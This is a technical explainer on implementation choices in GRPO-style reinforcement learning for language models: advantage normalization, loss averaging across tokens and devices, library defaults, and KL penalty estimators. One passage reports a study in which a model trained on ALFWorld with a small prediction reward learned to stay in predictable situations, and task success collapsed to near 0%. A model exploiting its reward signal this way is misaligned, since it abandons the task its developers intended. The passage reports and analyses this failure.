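The slope is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 4.6 at $p = 0.05$, so a small improvement on a prompt the policy solves 5% of the time counts more than twice as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. The slope is also about 4.6 at $p = 0.95$, so prompts the policy almost always solves get extra weight too.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems, from the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. These figures assume very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because the answers in a small group on such problems are often all correct or all incorrect.

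### Evidence for and against the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by $\sigma$ as an automatic step size in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They show that when $\sigma$ is small, the success rate on a prompt curves less sharply as the model's parameters change. The optimizer can then safely take larger steps, and dividing by $\sigma$ makes it do so. Their proof gives GRPO a better convergence guarantee than the undivided update if the average $\sigma$ is below 0.4. A single prompt's $\sigma$ is below 0.4 when the policy solves it less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. The proof also assumes that each question has exactly one correct response and that training on one question doesn't affect the others.

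In Ge and colleagues' experiments on mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with group normalization than with batch normalization or no normalization. The benefit appeared in the middle of training, when $\sigma$ differed most between prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

Other comparisons also give mixed results:

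| Task and model size | With division | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 60% | 85% |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 86% | 84% |
| Eight mathematics tests, 0.5 billion | 34.24% | 34.23% |
| Eight mathematics tests, 3 billion | 42.80% | 42.51% |

The first two rows come from *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025). Countdown is a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The study concludes that the division generally hurts, but only the smaller model's results support this. The mathematics results come from *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026). That paper compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, so its results in the right-hand column also omit the division by length.

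*Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral's reasoning model, compared group normalization, minibatch normalization and no normalization. It found no significant difference in test performance or response length, and used minibatch normalization because of the difficulty bias. *Part I* found that removing the division helped on easy training data, where most groups have nearly uniform rewards.

The small differences make sense for rewards of 0 and 1. In a group of eight with both right and wrong responses, $\sigma$ is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5. In a group of four, the most common size in the Countdown study, the factor is at most 1.15. If that study used only rewards of 0 and 1, reweighting is unlikely to explain a 25-point gap.

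Dropping the division also makes all advantages smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that they shrink by a factor of about three for a group of eight with one correct response, and by up to about ten for groups of 64 to 128. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that AdamW, the usual optimizer, cancels any uniform change of scale when there is no KL penalty. The proof assumes that the small constant in AdamW's denominator is negligible compared with the gradients, which may not hold with the larger value in OpenAI's PPO code. With a KL penalty, dropping the division requires a lower $\beta$ to keep the same balance between reward and penalty.

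Fontana and colleagues examined ten group-based algorithms, six of which divide by the group deviation, and found two other hidden biases. One affects opening tokens that all responses in a group share. The advantages sum to zero, so their effects on these tokens should cancel if the code weights responses equally. Dividing by response length makes the weights unequal and causes the bias, but dividing by the group deviation $\sigma$ doesn't, because $\sigma$ is the same for every response in the group.

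The other bias involves the clip. With plain gradient descent, a third step in the earlier two-action example changed nothing because the clip had reduced the gradient to zero. But AdamW also averages in previous gradients, so it would keep moving the policy past the clipping limit.

### Lucky guesses

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives a rare correct response a large advantage, even if the model guessed. In a group of 16 with one correct response, that response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would produce four correct responses on average, so a single one is poor evidence of reasoning. Wang, Basu and colleagues call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing "spurious".

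The problem is probably smaller for ordinary mathematics questions. Wang, Basu and colleagues classify 55.95% of the problems in a 7,500-problem training set as having a bounded set of possible answers, but that category includes problems whose answer is any whole number from −100 to 100. Always answering "2" would be right on only 2.69% of the problems.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct response an advantage of $c$ and every wrong one $-c\,n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses. They describe the size of the advantage as independent of the group's composition, but in the published formula this holds only for correct responses. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the wrong one gets $-15c$, compared with −3.87 under GRPO.

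SignBalance averaged 36.61% on the eight tests with the smallest model, about 2.4 points above GRPO. The gains were largest on multiple-choice tests, as the theory predicts. On MATH-500, which has open-answer problems, SignBalance scored three points lower than GRPO. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain was only one point. The scores for the smallest model come from each method's best checkpoint, which may exaggerate small differences.

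### Differences between implementations

The examples so far use the population standard deviation, which divides by $G$ and is NumPy's default. PyTorch defaults to the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ and gives advantages of +2.47 and −0.35 on the hard prompt and ±0.94 on the medium one.

If all groups are the same size, switching between the sample and population standard deviation multiplies every advantage by the same factor, which rarely matters. The choice matters more when filtering leaves groups of different sizes. If only one response is left in a group, the sample standard deviation is undefined and PyTorch returns NaN.

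Some algorithms use a leave-one-out baseline instead of the group mean, comparing each response with the average of the others. On the hard prompt, the correct response gets $1 - 0 = 1$, and each wrong one gets $0 - 1/7 = -0.143$. Multiplying by 7/8 gives +0.875 and −0.125, the same as subtracting the group mean. Bay and Yearick show that this holds for any rewards:

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}(R_i - b_i)$$

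Here $b_i$ is the average reward of the other responses. The group mean also includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the action, but according to the formula this only shrinks the advantages slightly. A programmer who uses leave-one-out instead of the group mean still has to decide whether to divide by $\sigma$.

Some programs generate many responses but train on only some of them. As with masking truncated responses, the code can calculate the mean and standard deviation before or after it discards the rest. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025), calculating them afterward worked better on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model.

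### Groups with identical rewards

If all responses to a prompt get the same reward, their differences from the mean and their standard deviation are zero. The advantages are then zero if the code adds $\epsilon$ to the denominator. Otherwise the code computes 0/0, which gives NaN. A group with zero advantages contributes nothing to the policy gradient, though a KL penalty in the loss still applies to its responses.

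With rewards of 0 and 1, a group of $G$ responses gives no gradient if all its rewards are equal, which happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy solves the prompt. For groups of eight, this is under 1% if the policy solves the prompt half the time and 66% if it solves the prompt 5% of the time. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would give no gradient. The estimate falls to 17% for groups of 64.

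DAPO's dynamic sampling discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them. Bay and Yearick simulated the methods on 6,000 artificial prompts. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, compared with 88% without the division. Part of that gap may come from smaller updates, because dropping the division at least halves every advantage. Dynamic sampling learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Each prompt had its own parameter, so the simulation can't show whether extra weight on hard prompts hurts the others.

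### Groups with nearly identical rewards

Dividing by $\sigma$ is riskier when rewards can take any value, because $\sigma$ can then be arbitrarily close to zero. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After division, both have advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, although the second group's differences are a tenth as large and may be noise. In the study's training runs, dropping the division led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that trains models to operate computers, turned the division off for the same reason.

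*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a much worse failure. Language models played ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. They also predicted what they would observe next, and the code added 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next. These additions total at most 0.1 over an episode, or 1% of the reward for completing a task. They resemble potential-based shaping, but its guarantee doesn't apply because the potential depends on the model's own predictions.

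When every attempt at a task fails, the prediction rewards are almost the only difference within the group. If $s_i$ is the change in accuracy and $\lambda$ its coefficient, then, ignoring a small penalty for invalid actions, the advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\bar{s}}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

The coefficient cancels, so reducing it doesn't make the prediction reward less important. Wang's code normalized the values from all the steps of four attempts together, up to 200 in total. In groups where every attempt failed, advantages reached 5 to 9 in size with the division and about 0.1 without it. The table gives success rates at the end of training for a 4-billion-parameter model.

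| Prediction reward | Division | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 49.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.0% |
| Yes | No | 51.6% |
| No | No | 52.6% |
| Yes | Yes, but groups that all failed are dropped | 39.6% |

With both the prediction reward and the division, success first reached 0% at step 85, while prediction accuracy rose to 100%. The model had learned to stay in situations it could predict. Coefficients of 0.01 and 0.03 led to the same collapse, and turning off the division afterward didn't restore the model.

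Most of these rates come from a single run, so the differences among those that didn't collapse mean little. The collapse is much better established, because it also occurred with 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models and with larger groups. The division did not cause a collapse without the prediction reward. Programmers who add a small continuous reward to a rare success reward should therefore turn off the division or check how large the advantages are in groups where every attempt fails.

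### Several rewards

Many programs that train language models add up several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format, and then normalize the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this discards information. Suppose two responses are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, normalizing with the sample standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better response now meets both goals instead of one.

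GDPO changes the order of the calculation:

1. Normalize each reward separately within the group.
2. Multiply each result by a weight and add them up.
3. Normalize the sums over the whole batch.

Totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41 before the last step. The weights have to come after the first step, because normalizing a reward cancels any weight already applied to it.

GDPO doesn't always distinguish responses that earn different rewards but have the same total. Suppose three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no gradient. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the two sets of normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu, Dong and colleagues write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages here.

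They tested the methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with five runs per method:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0% is the clearest evidence for keeping the division. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, but the format reward only ranged from 0 to 1. In a group where only the format differed, the division would have scaled that difference up to the size of a difference in correctness. Without it, groups with large differences in correctness probably dominated the update. If so, amplifying small differences, which ruined training on ALFWorld, was useful here because the smaller reward measured something the model needed to learn.

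A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems, with a second reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, scored 29.4% on AIME with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before training, the model scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses exceeded the limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO training. GDPO's lead over GRPO was less consistent in larger models. With a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO was as accurate as GDPO or slightly more accurate on three of the five tests.

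Wang also tried separate normalization on ALFWorld. It prevented the collapse, but the two runs scored 27.9% and 32.1% in the final evaluation, below matching runs without the prediction reward. Separate normalization still inflates the smallest differences in the prediction reward, and only the weight applied afterward limits their effect.

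## Averaging the loss over tokens and responses

After computing the advantages, the code computes a loss term for each token and combines the terms into a single number. Every way of averaging multiplies each term by some weight. A weight of 0.1 on a token's loss has the same effect as multiplying its advantage by 0.1, so the averaging rule is part of the objective. If all responses had the same length, the common rules would differ only by a constant factor. But one response to a prompt can be ten times as long as another, and the choice of rule then changes what the policy learns.

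### Three averaging rules

Suppose a prompt has $G$ responses and response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens. The three common rules give each token in response $i$ the following weight:

- Average within each response, then across responses: $1/(G\,T_i)$. GRPO's published formula uses this rule.
- Average over all tokens: $1/(T_1 + \dots + T_G)$. DAPO uses this rule.
- Divide by a fixed constant $L$, such as the maximum response length: $1/(G\,L)$. Dr. GRPO uses this rule.

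Suppose a correct response has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, a wrong response has 1,000 tokens and an advantage of −1, and $L$ is 2,000.

| Rule | Each correct token | Each wrong token | Correct response in total | Wrong response in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Over all tokens | 0.00091 | 0.00091 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Fixed constant | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

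Averaging within each response pushes each token in the wrong response down only a tenth as hard as it pushes each token in the correct response up. Token averaging and the fixed constant push every token equally hard, so the wrong response, which has ten times as many tokens, carries ten times the total weight. Its gradient may be less than ten times as large, because the gradients of individual tokens partly cancel if they point in unrelated directions. The ratio is then closer to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.

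A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum over tokens. The policy gradient multiplies the gradient of this sum by the advantage, without dividing by length. Dividing by the response's length $T_i$ is the same as replacing the advantage $\hat{A}_i$ with $\hat{A}_i/T_i$. Two wrong responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −1, then have effective advantages of −0.01 and −0.001, so training shifts probability from the short one to the long one. If both responses are correct, each with an advantage of +1, the effective advantages are +0.01 and +0.001, so training favors the short one.

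### Growing responses under GRPO

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning, and its responses kept getting longer during training. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing the loss by response length may explain part of the growth. Two of the projects that reproduced the growth used PPO code that also divided by length.

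To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Response length at first rose with the reward under both algorithms, so the division can't explain all of the growth. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining showed a similar difference in length.

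Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of length. However, that division scales the advantages of long and short responses to the same prompt equally.

In a smaller measurement on 100 GSM8K questions, *R²PO* (2026) also found that GRPO's wrong answers grew longer, from an average of 281 tokens early in training to 295 later, while its correct answers stayed at 212. The increase is only 5%, and if the model solved most of the questions, the average covers few wrong answers.

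The same division can make responses shorter on other tasks. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model for crowded scenes, whose output gets longer with each object it reports. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing by length gave the tokens in those outputs extra weight, which pushed the policy toward reporting fewer objects. The project divided by a fixed constant instead, as Dr. GRPO does.

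The bias may also be stronger in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio per response and clips whole responses instead of individual tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in GRPO, correct and wrong responses contribute roughly equally to each update, which limits the effect on length. GSPO clips a much larger share of tokens. That probably makes the contributions less equal, because clipping one long response removes all of its tokens from the update.

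### Why DAPO averages over tokens

*DAPO* argues for averaging over tokens when chains of thought are long, because averaging within responses gives each token of a long response little weight. The model then learns less from the reasoning steps in good long responses, and the penalty per token is too weak to discourage the gibberish and repetition that bad ones often contain. In DAPO's experiments, averaging within responses led to an unhealthy rise in response length and in the randomness of the model's choices.

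The accuracy gain from token averaging is uncertain. Adding it to three other changes raised DAPO's score on the 2024 AIME from 41% to 42%, and training also became more stable. nano-verl's *Recipe*, a page of reproduction results, lists 50% for DAPO without dynamic sampling and 44% without either dynamic sampling or token averaging. The 44% run used different hardware, and each score comes from a single training run, so the six-point gap is weak evidence of a larger benefit.

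DAPO's formula weights tokens differently from the current code in verl, the open-source training library on which DAPO is built. An implementation written from the formula therefore won't match verl's. The formula divides by the number of tokens in each prompt's group of responses and then averages over prompts. If the responses to one prompt total 2,000 tokens and those to another total 20,000, each token in the second group gets a tenth of the weight of a token in the first. The verl code divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so all tokens count equally.

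Token averaging also doesn't completely remove the length bias, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's GRPO code. The divisor still depends on the sampled responses, so one very long response lowers the weight of every token in the same average. This effect is small in a batch of thousands of responses.

### Length variation and the gap between right and wrong answers

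Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, argue that token averaging has a problem of its own. Suppose $k$ of $G$ responses are correct and the rewards are 0 and 1. With GRPO's normalized advantages, the objective under token averaging is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar{T}_+\,\bar{\delta}_+ - \bar{T}_-\,\bar{\delta}_-\right)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of tokens, $\bar{T}_+$ and $\bar{T}_-$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses, and $\bar{\delta}_+$ and $\bar{\delta}_-$ are the average token terms before multiplying by the advantage. If wrong responses are longer, they dominate the update. Averaging within each response removes the two lengths from the formula but gives tokens in long responses too little weight.

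Huang, Zeng and colleagues call this effect of length a bias, but the exact policy gradient also has it, because it sums over tokens. Dividing by a fixed constant, as Dr. GRPO does, leaves the same ratio between correct and wrong responses. So any argument against token averaging has to be based on how well training works in practice.

Their alternative, balanced aggregation, averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses:

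$$J = \frac{k}{G}\,J_+ + \frac{G-k}{G}\,J_-$$

$J_+$ is the average clipped term over all tokens in correct responses, and $J_-$ is the same average for wrong responses. Each group then has the same total weight as when the code averages within each response. Among the wrong responses, one with 1,000 tokens still counts five times as much as one with 200.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a limit of 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with a limit of 8,192. Each model trained for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris, with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives the highest accuracy during training and the accuracy at the last step, averaged over five mathematics tests and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

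| Model and training data | Within each response | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| 7B, Polaris | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| 1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| 1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

According to the abstract, balanced aggregation consistently improves final performance and stability, but the results in the table are more mixed. Balanced aggregation has the best final accuracy in three of the four settings and the best peak accuracy in two. Many of the differences are under one point, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The clearest difference is in the smaller model, which lost about five points after its peak with token averaging and just over two with balanced aggregation.

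Huang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits the 7B model and averaging within responses suits the 1.7B model. They attribute this to differences in response length, which they measured during training. The 7B model's responses varied more in length, which makes underweighting the long ones more harmful. The 1.7B model had a larger length gap between right and wrong answers, so token averaging shifted its updates further toward the wrong ones. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, earlier training and length limit. The pattern also has exceptions. The 7B model trained on DAPO-17k finished better with averaging within responses.

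They also point out that the 7B model's loss drifted far above zero with token averaging but stayed near zero with the other two rules. This drift follows from how the loss is averaged and doesn't show that training was going badly. When the probability ratios are close to 1, the loss is minus the weighted average advantage. In the earlier example, the loss is $(1{,}000 - 100)/1{,}100 = 0.82$ with token averaging and 0 when the code averages within each response.

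### Batches split across devices

Programs that train large models usually divide a batch among several devices, and each device often splits its share into micro-batches to save memory. If the program averages the loss over the tokens in each part and then averages the results, tokens get too much weight in parts that have fewer of them.

Together AI's *Gradient Accumulation & Token Normalization* gives an example with 900 valid tokens on one device and 100 on another. If the program divides each device's loss by that device's token count and then averages the two results, each token on the first device gets a weight of 1/1,800 and each token on the second gets 1/200. Every token should get 1/1,000. A token on the second device therefore counts nine times as much as one on the first, only because of where the program put it.

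This mistake can turn one averaging rule into another. Suppose the 100-token correct response and the 1,000-token wrong one are on separate devices, and the configuration file specifies token averaging. Each correct token gets a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{100} = 0.005$ and each wrong token gets 0.0005, the same weights as if the code had averaged within each response. With several responses in each part, the weights fall between those of the two rules. The objective depends on how many responses fit in memory, so running the same configuration on a graphics card with more memory changes what the policy learns.

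The solution is to count the valid tokens in all parts first, then divide each part's summed loss by that total. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* gives an example in which two micro-batches contain 10 and 6 valid tokens, so the code divides each micro-batch's summed loss by 16.

Many distributed-training libraries automatically average gradients across devices, which adds another division, by the number of devices $D$. The code has to multiply each device's loss by $D$ to cancel it. verl does this and raises an error if there are several devices and the caller hasn't supplied the total token count. Without the correction, every gradient would be too small by a factor of $D$. AdamW would compensate for most of that error, but it can't correct unequal weights between tokens.

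The other two rules are easier to split correctly across micro-batches. Averaging within each response requires only the total number of responses. Averaging each micro-batch separately is harmless if they all have the same number of responses, but programs that pack micro-batches by token count often put more responses in some than in others. Dividing by a fixed constant doesn't depend on the sampled lengths, provided the constant stays the same between batches. If the user doesn't set one, verl uses the width of the padded array, so each token's weight halves if that width changes from 2,000 to 4,000 between batches.

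Some libraries offer the correct, global token count and the local count as separate options. *Loss Types*, from the documentation of the SWIFT training library, describes two loss types that average over tokens, DAPO and BNPO. DAPO counts tokens across all processes, while BNPO counts only those in the local batch. The two give the same result on one device, so testing on a single graphics card won't reveal the difference.

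A direct test is to compute the loss for the same data with and without splitting it and check that the results match. verl's *[FR] Tests for gradient accumulation* (2025) is a feature request, opened on April 3, 2025, for this test under every averaging rule. The issue was still open in a later copy. The test data should include parts with very different token counts, because the error disappears when the counts are equal.

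### Defaults in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues found that five codebases, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF, divided their PPO losses by response length. TRL's GRPO trainer and verl now average over tokens by default. The table shows the settings that select each rule.

| Rule | TRL, `loss_type` | verl, `loss_agg_mode` |
|---|---|---|
| Within each response | `grpo` | `seq-mean-token-mean` |
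| Over all tokens | `dapo` (default) | `token-mean` (default) |
| Fixed constant | `dr_grpo` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` |

A copy of TRL's documentation on Mintlify states the default and marks the `grpo` option as not recommended. Hugging Face's own page, written when version 1.6.0 was the latest stable release, gives the matching formula. A paper that reports using "TRL's GRPO trainer with default settings" therefore didn't use GRPO's published averaging rule. In May 2026, Huang, Zeng and colleagues also described token averaging as verl's default.

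Switching loss types to change something else can also change the averaging rule. TRL's `sapo` option replaces PPO's hard clip with a smooth one, but its formula also averages within each response. A user who switches from the default to try the smooth clip also reintroduces the division by response length, so comparing the two runs would not separate the two effects.

The verl documentation is inconsistent about Dr. GRPO. A best-practices guide recommends `token-mean` to match both Dr. GRPO and DAPO, while the description of Dr. GRPO correctly specifies dividing the loss by a global constant. Both settings weight tokens within a batch equally, but only the constant keeps that weight the same across batches.

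The March 2025 finding about OpenRLHF covers only the PPO loss, and later versions may behave differently. Users can check their version by giving the loss function two responses of different lengths and comparing the gradients for individual tokens.

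## Applying the KL penalty

Training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens. The logged estimate can be right on average even when its gradient is too small, zero or in the wrong direction.

### The objective and the two placements

Written out in full, the objective with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

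Here $y$ is a whole response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Most researchers call this divergence the reverse KL. It averages over responses sampled from the policy, while the forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, averages over responses sampled from the reference model.

An exact calculation would have to cover every possible response, so code estimates the divergence from the responses it has already sampled. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, which lets the code compute one penalty term per token. It can put that term in either of two places:

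```
# Penalty in the reward
advantages = compute_advantages(rewards - beta * kl)

# Penalty in the loss
loss = (policy_loss + beta * kl).mean()
```

Automatic differentiation treats the KL penalty as a constant when it is part of the reward, but computes its gradient when it is part of the loss. Early RLHF systems, including the one by Ziegler and colleagues, put the penalty in the reward. GRPO moved it to the loss, which Lambert notes keeps it from interfering with the advantage estimates.

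### Three estimators

Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) is the usual source for three ways to compute the KL term for each token. Let $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.223$.

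| Estimator | Formula | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | $-\log r$ | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| K2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| K3 | $r - 1 - \log r$ | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 |

K1 follows directly from the definition of KL divergence. It is right on average but noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that the estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

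K3 adds $r - 1$ to K1. Under the policy, $r$ averages $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = 1$, so the added term averages zero and K3 is still correct on average. The added term also cancels much of the noise in K1. The two K3 values in the table are 0.19 apart, compared with 1.39 for K1, and K3 is never negative. K2 is only an approximation and works best when the two models are similar.

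### Why a correct estimate can have the wrong gradient

The divergence is an average of the form $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) f(y)$, where $f$ is the estimator. Changing the policy's parameters changes both how often each token comes up and the estimator's value for it, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) f(y) = \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla f(y)}_{\text{estimator in the loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,f(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{estimator in the reward}}$$

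Putting the estimator in the loss gives only the part of the gradient with $\nabla f$, because automatic differentiation does not account for how the parameters affected the sampling. Putting it in the reward gives only the part with $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. An estimator can therefore average to the correct KL value and still give the wrong gradient in either place.

In the two-token example, the policy chooses tokens with a softmax over two adjustable scores, called logits. The gradient of the sampled token's log-probability on A's logit is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With K1 in the reward, the average gradient is

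$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(-0.470)(0.5) + (0.916)(-0.5)\right] = -0.347$$

which is correct. The gradient is negative because raising A's logit would reduce the divergence. The table gives the results for other placements.

| Placement | Gradient on A's logit |
|---|---|
| True gradient | −0.347 |
| K1 in the reward | −0.347 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | −0.347 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.300 |
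| K3 in the reward | −0.047 |

Putting K1 in the loss gives an average gradient of zero. The reference model is frozen, so differentiating $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ leaves only $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero. The penalty appears in the logs and adds noise to the updates, but it does not keep the policy close to the reference model. K3's gradient has two nonzero parts, −0.300 and −0.047, so it is correct only if the code puts K3 in both the reward and the loss.

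K2 in the loss gives the right gradient even though its average is not the KL divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) both show this. Differentiating K2, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$, gives K1 times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the same expression that K1 in the reward gives.

With K3 in the loss, the entire penalty comes from $r - 1$, the term meant to reduce noise. Tang and Munos demonstrate this by multiplying that term by a constant. The average stays at 0.223 for any constant, but doubling the term doubles the gradient to −0.600, and removing it leaves no penalty. They conclude that K3 in the loss is a bug, not a design choice, and cite the TRL and Open Instruct libraries and GRPO's published pseudocode as examples.

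Putting K3 in the loss produces the gradient of the forward KL. (Tang and Munos use the opposite names, so they call this the reverse KL.) A programmer who wants the forward KL could therefore use K3 in the loss, but the code would still log an estimate of the reverse KL.

### Effects on later tokens

A token-by-token KL penalty in the loss can miss part of the gradient of the divergence between whole responses, even if the gradient for each token is correct. Suppose the policy and the reference model both give A and B a probability of 0.5 as the first token. The KL divergence of the policy's next-token probabilities from the reference model's is 1 after A and 0 after B. Choosing A less often would reduce the divergence between whole responses, and the true gradient on A's first-token logit is 0.25. The token-by-token penalty gives an average gradient of 0 there because the two models agree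 on the first token.

K1 in the reward handles this correctly if the code adds up the penalties of all later tokens when it computes an advantage, as it does for other rewards. If the code instead uses only a token's own penalty, the advantage again leaves out that token's effect on later tokens.

Tang and Munos measured the difference in on-policy distillation, where a small model writes responses and learns to match a larger model's probabilities for them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a 70-billion-parameter one. Putting K3 in the loss did little to reduce the reverse KL. The correct token-by-token gradient reduced it steadily, and methods that included each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

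The choice mattered much less when the trained model was close to the reference model. In a second experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MATH problems with a weak KL penalty. At the same distance from the reference model, it reached similar rewards with K3 in the loss and with the correct token-by-token gradient. With K1 in the loss, it moved farthest from the reference model for a given reward, as expected if K1 in the loss applies no penalty.

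### Training with the four placements

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) has the most direct comparison of K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss. Its first experiment used a tiny model of binary sequences, for which the exact gradient could be calculated. Only K1 in the reward gave a gradient estimate with low bias, and K3 in the reward gave the most biased estimate.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with five responses per prompt, a limit of 1,024 tokens and $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The current policy generated every batch.

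| Placement | Correct average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was stable only at $\beta = 0.1$. Qwen was unstable at $\beta = 1$, but the paper's accounts of the Qwen run at 0.1 contradict each other. The stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs without a penalty, which is consistent with the penalty's gradient averaging zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise added by the penalty made the other runs unstable.

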